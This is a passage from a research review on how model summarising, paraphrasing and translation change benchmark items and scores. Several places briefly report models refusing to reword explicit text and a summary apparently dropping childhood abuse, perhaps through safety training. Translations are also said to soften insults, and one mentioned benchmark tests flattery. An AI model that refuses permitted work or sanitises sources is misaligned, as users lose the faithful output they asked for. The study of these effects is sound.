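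Newer models also change the political slant of news. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They asked for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries and scored them with one automatic evaluator. The summaries tended to drift towards the centre, though Grok 4 expressed a leaning far more readily than the other models. An evaluator that rates too many texts as centrist would exaggerate this drift.

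*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found nearly the opposite when models summarised sets of articles with equal shares from the left, centre and right. A balanced result would have been a third of each, but every model family under-represented the centre. Small Qwen2.5 models produced 44% to 54% left-leaning text, and Llama 3 models produced about 50% to 56% right-leaning text. Both findings may be right, since combining conflicting articles is a different task from condensing one. But a benchmark builder cannot assume that summaries lean in a known direction and correct for it.

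### Changes in tone and a preference for openings

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, compared summaries with their source texts. They sampled 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini summarised them. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the team counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing. This definition is narrower than Pastorino and Moosavi's, since a summary can shift blame without changing the overall tone.

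For the reviews, the label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, it changed in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases. At most 4% of the review summaries and under 1% of the interview summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse.

The direction of the smaller changes helps to separate bias from noise. In the reviews, all four models systematically distorted the texts, moving them towards neutral at least three times as often as away from it, mostly by toning down praise. In the interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo and the larger Llama model moved texts towards neutral about as often as away from it. Inconsistent labelling of borderline texts could produce a similar pattern, so the higher figure for interviews isn't necessarily evidence of more bias.

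A summary can change a review's tone by leaving out some of its remarks. One reviewer praised a tablet's speed and reported enjoying it "most of the time", but was returning it because of its limited storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the complaints and some of the praise but omitted the remarks about speed and enjoyment. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

Alessa and colleagues tested whether summaries favour early passages by dividing each source into thirds and measuring how close in meaning the summary was to each third. Between 4.0% and 7.6% of summaries were closer to the first third than to the middle third by more than a set margin. Some of these may be good summaries, because an interview's introduction often states its main subject. The preference is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the summary also leaves out something important.

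### Details about people

Age often matters in medicine, since a dose that is safe for an adult may harm a child. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep information about age when they combine medical studies. The team started from 44 published systematic reviews, which combine the findings of many studies. Each review concerned children, adults or older adults. GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5-14B and Longformer, an older model built for long scientific texts, had to write an abstract for each review from the abstracts of the underlying studies, about 1,200 in all.

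The team then counted how many age terms from the published review were missing. All three models lost the most information about adults. GPT-4.1 nano omitted 19% of adult terms, Qwen 22% and Longformer about half, while losses for older adults ranged from 2% to 8%. Models may treat the word "adult" as dispensable because adults are the default subjects of medical research. Naming the age group in the prompt cut Qwen's omissions for adults to 7% but doubled GPT-4.1 nano's to 38%.

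A manual check of 60 automatic age annotations found 59 correct, so the age labels appear sound. The comparison is less exact, because a published review can mention ages that were not in the abstracts the models received, and each age group had only 14 or 15 reviews. Losing age information is still serious for a medical benchmark, because a model could lose points for a reasonable answer if a question omits the patient's age but keeps its original answer key.

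Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, studied more personal material: 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. The interviews are private, so the team could use only models that ran on secure hardware (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B). Three psychology researchers read eight interviews in full and rated the summaries.

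Subbiah and colleagues repeatedly noticed that models omitted or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A summary of another interview left out the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had discussed in depth. The researchers think the model's safety training may have caused this omission. A model also turned a Black interviewee's account of having had few positive encounters with white people into "hatred for white people".

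The summaries also made events sound too positive. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included an instruction to focus on how the person found meaning in life. A benchmark builder who wants a neutral retelling would probably leave out that instruction.

Subbiah and colleagues also found differences by race and gender. The raters saw racial stereotypes in about a fifth of the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen summaries of Black interviewees' stories, and in none of those about white interviewees. But they rated summaries of only eight interviews, two for each combination of race and gender, so these rates are very uncertain. Automatic measures covering all 154 interviews also found group differences, many of them small. The deaths and abuse left out of the summaries are stronger evidence, since anyone with access to the interviews can confirm the omissions.

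### From changed text to changed answers

These summary studies measure changes in text, not in benchmark scores. A model might give the same answer despite a missing detail, or a single missing word might change which answer is correct.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closest to measuring both. The researchers used 70 short requests, such as a mortgage application, each with arguments for and against approval. They varied the person's age, gender and background, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise the requests in English and Dutch. A script masked the words that identified the group, and the researchers asked for a yes-or-no decision based on the masked summary. If the summaries had described some groups more favourably, the decisions should have differed between groups.

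The only significant difference between groups was by age, for GPT-3.5 in English, and Huijzer and Chen note that it could be due to chance. The summaries were more neutral in tone than the original requests. This is good evidence that the models summarised these short, balanced requests similarly for each group. The result may not apply to long personal stories, where a model has much more to leave out.

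The test looked for unequal treatment, so it could miss a change that affected every group. The paper's regression results suggest that such a change occurred. Converted to probabilities, the baseline terms imply that GPT-4o had about an 88% chance of approving a typical English request when it read the full text and 49% when it read the masked summary. For GPT-3.5, the chance fell from 52% to 46%. These estimates are for 65-year-old European-American men whose group the original text stated explicitly. Masking may account for much of the drop, but Huijzer and Chen did not report decisions on masked full texts, so its effect can't be separated from that of summarising. Even so, the results show that equal treatment of groups doesn't guarantee that a summary preserves the original decision.

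### Rewording moral dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum that also supplied the Moral Dilemma Dataset, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 11 altered versions of each post. Four other models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or answered that more information was needed.

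Three of the alterations were small edits: removing an unimportant sentence, changing a trivial detail, and adding an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the narration. One kept the first person but removed the forum's language, and the other retold the story neutrally in the third person. The team compared each new verdict with the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

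| Model | Verdicts changed by small edits | Verdicts changed by new narration | Original posts with differing verdicts in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

On average, small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and new narration changed 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits falls mostly within the models' ordinary inconsistency, which ranged from about 4% to 13%.

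That comparison probably understates the effect of small edits. The last column counts a post if any of three runs differed, whereas the other columns compare one new verdict with the majority of three. If a model's runs split between two verdicts, random variation should change only about a third to two-thirds as many verdicts as the last column counts. For GPT-4.1, that would be at most 2.6%, well below the observed 7.3%. For DeepSeek, random variation could explain the whole effect.

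The 24.3% figure also includes effects other than the change of narrator. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person rewrites changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person rewrites changed 27.3%, only six points more. Both kinds of rewrite also came with a new question and new answer labels. The original prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole", while one of the first-person prompts asked whether the author was at fault.

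In the same paper, moving the instructions into a system message, a separate place for general instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts on 100 unaltered texts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. The new questions and labels could therefore explain much of the effect of new narration. The effect still matters for benchmarks, because builders who reword forum posts usually have to replace the forum's question too.

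A third group of edits added or replaced a sentence to influence the verdict, and changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one post, a man worried about having questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The verdicts from three of the four models changed from blaming nobody to blaming him. A summariser that cuts expressions of doubt could have a similar effect, even if it keeps every event.

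### What the reviewers missed

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas, and both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict. One reported smaller, unintended changes in 19 items and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that only one item was on both lists, which is no better than chance. A reviewer can therefore correctly judge that a rewrite preserves the conflict and still miss a change that could affect the verdict.

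### Changed verdicts and changed scores

Verdicts can change without much effect on an average score, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. After the rewrites with new narration, 1,852 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to assigning blame, while 1,254 went the other way. A benchmark that reported only how often models blamed the narrator would therefore have shown a rise of about 2.5 percentage points (598 of roughly 23,500 verdicts), even though almost a quarter of the verdicts had changed.

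Scores on a benchmark that compares each verdict with a human one could change more, since a model gains or loses a point on each dilemma separately. The size of the change could also differ between models, as the table shows that new narration changed far more of Qwen's verdicts than GPT-4.1's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not rank the models against human verdicts, so it is unknown whether their order would change. Agreement between the models rose by about one percentage point after the changes in narration, so the rewrites did not generally make their verdicts diverge.

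### Rewording factual questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how rewording benchmark questions affects model rankings. They took almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question, leaving the answer options and their order unchanged. They then tested 34 models, mostly open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

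Across all six wordings, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most were also less accurate on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher.

The paraphrases changed the models' rankings little. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order, leaving ties aside. For comparing these models, the paraphrases mostly shifted scores in the same direction by similar amounts.

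Part of this stability comes from the choice of models. Their average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and a paraphrase is unlikely to reverse a gap of 40 points. The best four models were within about three points of one another, and a high correlation across the whole group is weak evidence that their order was stable.

The loss of accuracy has at least three possible causes. Models may depend too much on particular wording, they may have memorised the original questions, or the paraphrases may have damaged some questions. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models tended to do worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, which would fit memorisation, but the trend was not statistically significant. They relied on automatic evidence that the paraphrases kept the questions' meaning. For instance, the first and fifth paraphrases gave the same average accuracy,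 but this would also happen if both had lost the same detail. They plan to check the paraphrases manually.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports a similar loss for two 7-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy on science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the questions were reworded. Some wrong answers became right, but more right answers became wrong. Such tests can also measure how much scores change from rewording alone, which gives a baseline for judging the larger changes that translation makes.

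Refusals had almost no effect on these factual benchmarks. GPT-4o mini declined to paraphrase 31 of Lunardi and colleagues' questions, typically because of explicit content. *RoParQ* (2025), another paraphrase benchmark, lost two questions with pornographic content because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not reword them.

### Why moral items may react more

A multiple-choice science question usually has one correct answer, and making the wording more formal doesn't change it. The answer options also help the model recover the intended meaning. Many moral dilemmas have no single correct answer, and when a case is close, a small change in wording can change the verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed much more often than verdicts that blamed only the other party.

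The wording of a dilemma can also be evidence. A narrator who admits to overreacting gives a reason to assign some blame, whereas a guilty tone in a chemistry question has no bearing on the answer. It can also matter whether the text describes an action or an omission, because people often judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models showed this bias more strongly than people did, although it used only 13 pairs of scenarios. A summariser that changes "he didn't warn her" to "he misled her" could therefore change the verdict as well as the tone.

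Forum posts may also be harder to paraphrase faithfully. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that model-written paraphrases generally preserved meaning better for technical texts than for informal ones. It suggests that technical texts contain more stable facts to retain.

Rewording a moral item does not always change how models answer it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision problems, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. The paraphrases had to pass checks for equivalent meaning and unchanged constraints, and the authors found no change of meaning in the 50 they inspected themselves.

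*ManagerBench* (2025) tests whether models put business goals ahead of safety. When GPT-4o paraphrased the goals in the benchmark's scenarios, one Gemini model's score on the harm measure rose by five points, while the scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Qwen model changed by less than 0.2 points.

*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse stored information about a user, for example by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. It also checked how rewording affected newer models' results. After rewording, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. On a separate test of whether models flatter the user, GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 52%. The check used only 50 samples, so Gemini's eight-point rise could represent as few as four samples.

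These three checks report changes in overall scores, where answers that changed in opposite directions can cancel out. They also made narrower changes than the forum rewrites, which altered the narration, the question and the answer labels together. The difference between moral and factual items may therefore come as much from the kind of rewrite and the way researchers counted changes as from the subject. To separate these causes, researchers would need to apply the same rewrites to both kinds of item and compare the same models' answers one by one.

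## Before-and-after tests of translation

A translation has to replace nearly all the key words of a question, whereas a paraphrase can keep them. Some words have no good equivalent in the other language, and grammar may force the translator to add or drop information.

The simplest fault is a wrong word. In the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, one answer option should be the country Turkey but was translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* points out that this option is the correct answer, so a model that reads Icelandic well may reject it and get the question wrong.

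Grammar can reveal an answer, as the feminine *agotada* did in the invented tenancy item, or erase the difference between two answers. "He was exhausted" and "she was exhausted" are translated the same way in Swahili, where the verb doesn't show gender, so an item that asks a model to choose between them no longer tests anything.

Even an accurate translation can distort a test. It may keep English sentence structure, which could help a model that learned mostly from English text, or it may require knowledge of American schools and courts. A translator may also soften an insult while keeping its literal meaning.

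### Bias scores in eight languages

Kumar measured whether translation changes bias scores more than rewording does. The test had 362 English items. Kumar took 200 from StereoSet and 125 from BBQ, two widely used bias benchmarks, and wrote the other 37. Kumar translated the items into seven languages with Google Translate, then ran ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on every version. Kumar removed 37 translations in which the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped endings had become identical, mostly because a pronoun had lost its gender.

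The score compares how likely a model finds each ending. Let p be the model's average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) for the stereotyped ending, and q the same for the other ending, with both averages taken as geometric means. Then:

> stereotype score = p / (p + q)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the score is 0.6.

Kumar measured how far scores move when the language stays the same by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Claude Opus 5.5 also reworded 100 of the items. These rewordings give the noise floor, which was typically about 0.008 for the round-trip machine translations. Scores on individual items moved much further, in both directions. Kumar calculates that the average of 360 such movements would usually be about 0.008 from zero even if rewording had no overall effect.

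The table shows the results, averaged over the ten models. The English average was 0.536.

| Language | Average score | Drop below English | Drop beyond rewording | Correlation with English item scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
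| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.20 |

Scores fell for all 70 model-language pairs. All ten models read the same translations, so these results are not independent. Kumar therefore also averaged over the models and compared each item's drop with its change under rewording. The drop clearly exceeded the effect of rewording in Hindi, Korean and Swahili. The results for French, Chinese and Arabic were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable difference. This test would have detected an extra drop of 0.02 only 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, so the borderline results are inconclusive.

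Most of the drop came from the StereoSet items. No language had a clear drop on the BBQ items and Kumar's own items alone, though there were fewer of these. By subject, the drop was clearest for items about gender, at 0.039.

### Stereotypes that do not carry over

Scores for individual items help show why a lower average need not mean weaker stereotypes. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.48 when Kumar reworded items in English, but only 0.23 when Google Translate put them into another language. A model's preference on an English item was therefore a poor guide to its preference on the translation.

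One item describes an elderly woman who is setting up a smartphone and either needs constant help or manages alone. In English, Qwen-2.5 scored 0.93 and Aya-23 scored 0.83, so both strongly favoured the stereotype. In Spanish, Qwen still favoured it (0.72), but Aya favoured the non-stereotypical option (0.32). In Chinese, Aya favoured the stereotype even more strongly than in English (0.88).

A weak link between English and Hindi scores could by itself produce the drop. The English average starts above 0.5 because the benchmarks collect stereotypes that English-trained models tend to reproduce. If a high English score barely predicts a high Hindi score, the Hindi average will move towards 0.5, however biased the model is in Hindi. For instance, a model could have a strong caste bias that the translated items don't test. Kumar wrote a few items on such subjects but left them out of the comparison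 because they have no English originals.

The correlation could also be low because the scores outside English are unreliable. To test this, Kumar had another model reword the Hindi and Spanish items within the same language. The old and new scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.82, so they were quite stable. But the rewordings kept the words that distinguish the two endings, and translation has to change those words. Most of the usable items came from BBQ, although StereoSet had produced most of the drop. The result makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the models' stereotypes differ between languages.

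Translation errors explain little of the drop. Claude Opus 5.5 compared all 2,497 usable translations with their originals and judged that 69% fully preserved the contrast between the two endings. Errors in the rest included translating the name "Ebony" as the wood and "dumb" as "mute" in Hindi. Scores fell more on these translations. But when Kumar kept only the faithful ones, the drop beyond rewording was still 0.018, compared with 0.020 for the full set, and the correlation with English rose only to 0.27. The judge was a language model, so it may have missed errors that a native speaker would notice.

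The faithful translations are also the best guide to what would happen if a language model did the translating. A model with the right instructions might well recognise "Ebony" as a name, but it probably couldn't prevent a drop that also appears in accurate translations.

Some shifts were specific to particular models. Qwen-2.5 and OLMo-2 leaned further towards the stereotypes than the other eight models in English, but had the two lowest scores in Swahili. Qwen-2.5's score fell by 0.057 and BLOOMZ's by only 0.005. But the models' averages are close together, and Kumar warns against ranking models by them.

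Simple mistakes in preparing the data can hide these effects. StereoSet's public release labels the counter-stereotyped ending 0, which is easy to reverse by mistake, and BBQ lists its answers in random order. When Kumar deliberately mishandled both, the models appeared to lean slightly against stereotypes in English, and no drop in any language was statistically reliable.

### A "translation tax" in Chinese

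On tests of knowledge, translation could raise scores as well as lower them. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, separate the two effects:

> score on translated items − score on natural Chinese items = gain from English cues − loss from translation errors

An English cue is any trace of the original English text, such as its word order, that helps a model answer without fully understanding the Chinese. Lin and colleagues call the gain from such cues the translation tax. Nobody can observe it directly, because no Chinese speaker wrote the same items from scratch, so the team tried four indirect estimates.

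The first test used back-translation. DeepSeek translated Chinese versions of MMLU and Belebele questions into English, and three GPT models answered both the translations and the English originals. If the round trip removes helpful cues, the models should do better on the originals. They scored 2.2 percentage points higher on the originals on average, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. The evidence is fragile, because GPT-5.4 mini often returned no readable answer, and without that model the gap was 1.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Errors in translating back into English would also lower scores on the translations, so even a reliable gap would not show that lost cues caused it.

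For the second estimate, the team planned to have bilingual people rate how visible the English cues were in each item, but one language model rated 30 items instead. The team could compare 26 of these with a GPT model's answers. The GPT model did equally well on both English versions of 25 items, which left too little variation to test anything.

The third compared the translated MMLU questions with INCLUDE, a set of questions from real Chinese exams.

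| Model | Translated MMLU (%) | Native Chinese exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 72.7 | 85.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o scores higher than DeepSeek and Qwen-Max on the translated test but lower on the native one, so someone choosing a model for Chinese users could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests. Translation may not be the cause, because the tests cover different material and Chinese developers' models may be stronger on the native test's material. GLM-4.5 also showed the opposite pattern.

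For the fourth estimate, DeepSeek rewrote 119 of the translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese, keeping the content the same, and the team compared scores before and after. Across five models, scores rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions that the team had classed in advance as having many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those with few.

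That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the team had grouped the items by how the GPT models answered them. An item went into the first group if all three GPT models got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese. Some of those wrong answers were probably slips that a second attempt would correct even with the same wording. In the second group, the GPT models had answered everything correctly, so their scores could not rise. The increase in the first group's scores also counts against the idea of a tax, because if English cues were inflating those scores, removing the cues should have lowered them. Clumsy Chinese seems to have hurt the models at least as much as English cues helped them.

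An early run of this experiment appeared to show that rewriting affected the GPT models and the Chinese developers' models differently. The apparent difference arose because the prompt mistakenly labelled each answer option twice, as in "A. A.", and GLM-4.5 depended on the extra labels. After the team corrected the prompt, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The team also found that two of the 228 questions it sampled from the released Chinese MMLU were entirely different from the English originals.

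Lin and colleagues reject correcting for the tax by subtracting a single number from every translated score, because their estimates differ in size and depend on the item, the model and the method. Subtracting two points from every model's score, for example, would not change the order of GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, even though results on the native exams cast doubt on that order.

The effect may be much larger for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. LILT, which sells translation and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports that agents' scores rose by an average of 20.7 points, and by 28.3 for Korean, after repairs to a machine-translated benchmark. A larger effect on agents is still plausible, because their answers had to match the expected text exactly, so one mistranslated name could make a correct answer count as wrong.

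### Agreement with users' judgments

Another way to assess a translated test is to compare its ranking of models with the ranking users would give. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, made this comparison as part of a survey of 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. About 61% of the benchmarks used no translation. People had translated 13%, Google Translate 9% and GPT models 5%.

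Wu and colleagues compared how benchmarks ranked 30 models with how the models ranked on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For Chinese, a machine-translated MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the votes, while CMMLU, a similar test made from real Chinese exam questions, reached 0.68. They conclude that benchmark builders need local tests, not just translations of English ones.

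The contrast is based on one native test in one language. With 30 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.8 for CMMLU and 0.1 to 0.7 for the translated MMLU. A version by human translators scored 0.49, so better translation hardly helped. This suggests that the problem is more MMLU's content, much of which is American, than the wording.

Subject matter also made a bigger difference than translation. ARC, a set of American school science questions, reached 0.82 after Google Translate translated it into Chinese, higher than the native exams. Mathematics questions reached 0.86. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on language, so translation affects it less.

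In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sorted by hand the errors a Qwen3 model made on competition mathematics problems in 11 languages. Most were errors of reasoning or arithmetic, as were all of those in French, Russian and Thai. In these cases the model had understood the translated problem but failed to solve it. A well-translated mathematics problem can therefore still be weak evidence of how well a model handles Thai.

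Their results also give reason to doubt that native questions solve the problem. Across six models, scores on INCLUDE's native exam questions correlated at −0.26 with users' votes. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, especially since they were three pairs of closely related systems. But both studies suggest that a test's subject can matter more for agreement with users than whether it was translated.

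### What Icelandic readers found

Scores alone can't show whether a translation makes sense. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, three researchers with training in Icelandic linguistics read samples from 12 Icelandic tests and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They marked none of the 250 items they read from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as valid. In a sample of only 28 items from a machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% were valid. The researchers found no severely flawed items in a version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted.

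Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two translated versions of ARC. The readers judged 37% of the sampled items severely flawed in one version and 7% in the other, although they agreed less about the worse version. One item in the worse version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The same model can therefore produce tests of very different quality, perhaps depending on its instructions.

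The better version also replaced many names with Icelandic ones, presumably at the builders' request. In one question, the scientist whose process reduced bacteria in milk became "Louis Guðmundsson". Adapting names makes sense for an invented pupil, but here it removed Louis Pasteur's name, which is a clue to the answer.

Gender caused a more serious problem in GAMBIT+, which tests whether tools that rate translations score one gender higher. The test needs pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a job title. Many such pairs don't exist in Icelandic, which generally uses masculine titles for everyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced them anyway, inventing a feminine word for "writer" and in one case adding "(fem.)" to an unchanged title that was itself made up. A rating tool may be right to mark down the invented word as bad Icelandic, but the test would count the lower score as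 gender bias.

The readers may have been stricter because they knew which tests were machine-made. They also judged the items without running any models, and a model can often interpret a clumsy question correctly, so the effect on rankings is unknown.

### Professional translators make mistakes too

Human translation is imperfect too, so machine translation should not be judged against a perfect human standard. FLORES+, a benchmark for translation systems, covers more than 200 languages. Professional translators worked from English sentences, reviewers checked the results, and its builders claim a quality score above 90%. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences.

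The checkers accepted 34 of the 50 sentences in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and one in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one English sentence, police asked protesters to move because traffic was building up. In the translation, this became a request to "organize the houses that blocked the way".

On the team's main quality score, all four languages fell below 90%, ranging from 40% for Jinghpaw to 76% for Japanese. The comparison with the builders' claim is inexact because they never published their formula. Asante Twi reached 94% on a second formula that divides the errors by the number of words. Another reviewer might also have been more lenient, especially in South Azerbaijani, where usage varies and most of the complaints were about spelling.

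Some faults came from the English source text. The Jinghpaw checker knew of no settled term for "pit stop", and the language has no native word for spring because the region doesn't have four seasons. A careful translator could explain such terms, but the sentence would still be about an unfamiliar subject.

Translations described as human may be partly machine-made. Belebele's developers state that people translated it without machine help, but the Icelandic researchers suspect that some translators used software. The translation confuses a bird with a country, a mistake that a fluent speaker would be unlikely to make. A human-translated test is therefore useful for comparison, but it is not a reliable standard unless someone has checked it.

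Many languages can be tested only with flawed translations, and leaving them out also creates bias. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) translated four tasks into 198 languages. They found that existing benchmarks, because of the languages they include, overstate how well models perform in low-resource languages (those with little digital text). They consider machine translation not yet fully reliable but too useful to ignore.

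### When an insult loses its force

Harmful text is hard to translate because its harm often lies in tone. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can add toxic content or obscure it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) notes that a safety-tuned model may also refuse to translate such text.

Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, tried to keep translation from softening offensive language. Singlish is a Singaporean mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. The team prompted GPT-4o mini with example translations that volunteers had chosen because they kept the slang, tone and offensiveness of the originals. Raters scored 200 of the model's translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone.

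The Malay and Chinese translations averaged close to the reference translations that the volunteers had written or selected (4.09 against 4.08 for Malay, and 3.83 against 4.07 for Chinese). Tamil averaged only 2.49, against 3.30 for its references. The raters said the Tamil output was often over-sanitised, with softened insults and polite substitutes, even where the literal meaning was correct.

The size of the Tamil problem is uncertain. Only two people rated that language, and the reference translations covered 20 sentences rather than the same 200. The references also scored low, which suggests that Singlish abuse is hard to translate into Tamil at all. The volunteers, who worked in the public sector, applied stricter moral standards when they wrote their own translations, so people can soften abuse too.

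Softening can also leave a benchmark with labels that no longer fit, the same risk as in the reworded Reddit dilemmas. Suppose a translation turns a vicious post labelled "hateful" into a mildly rude one. A model that correctly judges the translated post to be rude but not hateful will lose a point, while a stricter model that flags any rudeness will gain one. Softening can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their average score.

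Benchmark builders can ask the translator to preserve tone. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of Urdu hate speech, tells each model to preserve a post's intensity and not to "soften or sanitise" it. But the Tamil results suggest that even carefully chosen examples may not be enough.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, reports more favourable results. It used a classifier to compare toxicity before and after translation, adjusting for the classifier's tendency to score some languages higher than others. It concludes that both its own systems and the competing ones reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. However, the check flags only translations that become more toxic, so it would miss an insult that became polite. The result is therefore better evidence that translation doesn't add abuse than that it doesn't remove it.

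Translation can also make a safety tool look better than it is. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe a classifier that labels text safe or unsafe in 100 languages. They trained it on machine-translated data and used machine-translated benchmarks for its main tests outside English. They acknowledge that translation quality limits what the test scores can show. If translation softened the training and test data in the same way, the classifier could do well without learning to recognise abuse as native speakers write it.

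The larger version of CREST averaged between 83 and 86 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, across translated tests in 11 less-resourced languages. It scored 57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, which uses naturally collected material. Bansal and Mishra see this as a sign of the gap between translated and natural data. But the two kinds of test also differ in subject, and the smaller version of CREST scored 69 on the same material, so translation can't account for the whole difference.

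IndicSafe, a safety test written in Indian languages, permits a closer comparison because CREST was tested on both the original and an English translation. The larger CREST classifier scored 81.8 on the original and 84.9 on the translation. It may work better in English, or the translation may have made the harm more explicit. Either way, the English score overstates how well the classifier would protect people who write in the original languages.

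## Model-written test data compared with human-written data

A test item that a model writes from scratch is the extreme case of rewriting, because no human wording remains. Evidence about such items applies only in part to benchmarks that keep a human source, because a model that writes the whole item may control its subject, phrasing and answer. When a model rewords a forum post, it controls the phrasing, but the post's author chose the subject and people may have supplied the answer.

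### The crossed design

A model may do well on its own test because the model is strong or because the test is easy. To rule out both explanations, researchers have several models each write a test, then have every model take every test. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on its own test beyond what its ability and the test's difficulty explain.

Suppose three models each write a tenancy test and score as follows.

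| Model tested | Ash's test | Birch's test | Cedar's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 84 | 75 | 70 |
| Birch | 75 | 74 | 65 |
| Cedar | 70 | 65 | 64 |

The models average 74 on their own tests and 70 on each other's, so the average self-bias is four points. Differences in model ability and test difficulty cancel out, because each model and each test appears once among the three own-test scores and twice among the other six.

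Looking only at one model's scores can mislead. In the example, all three models have the same four-point advantage on their own tests. Cedar still scores lower on its own test (64) than on the other two (67.5 on average), but only because it wrote the hardest test.

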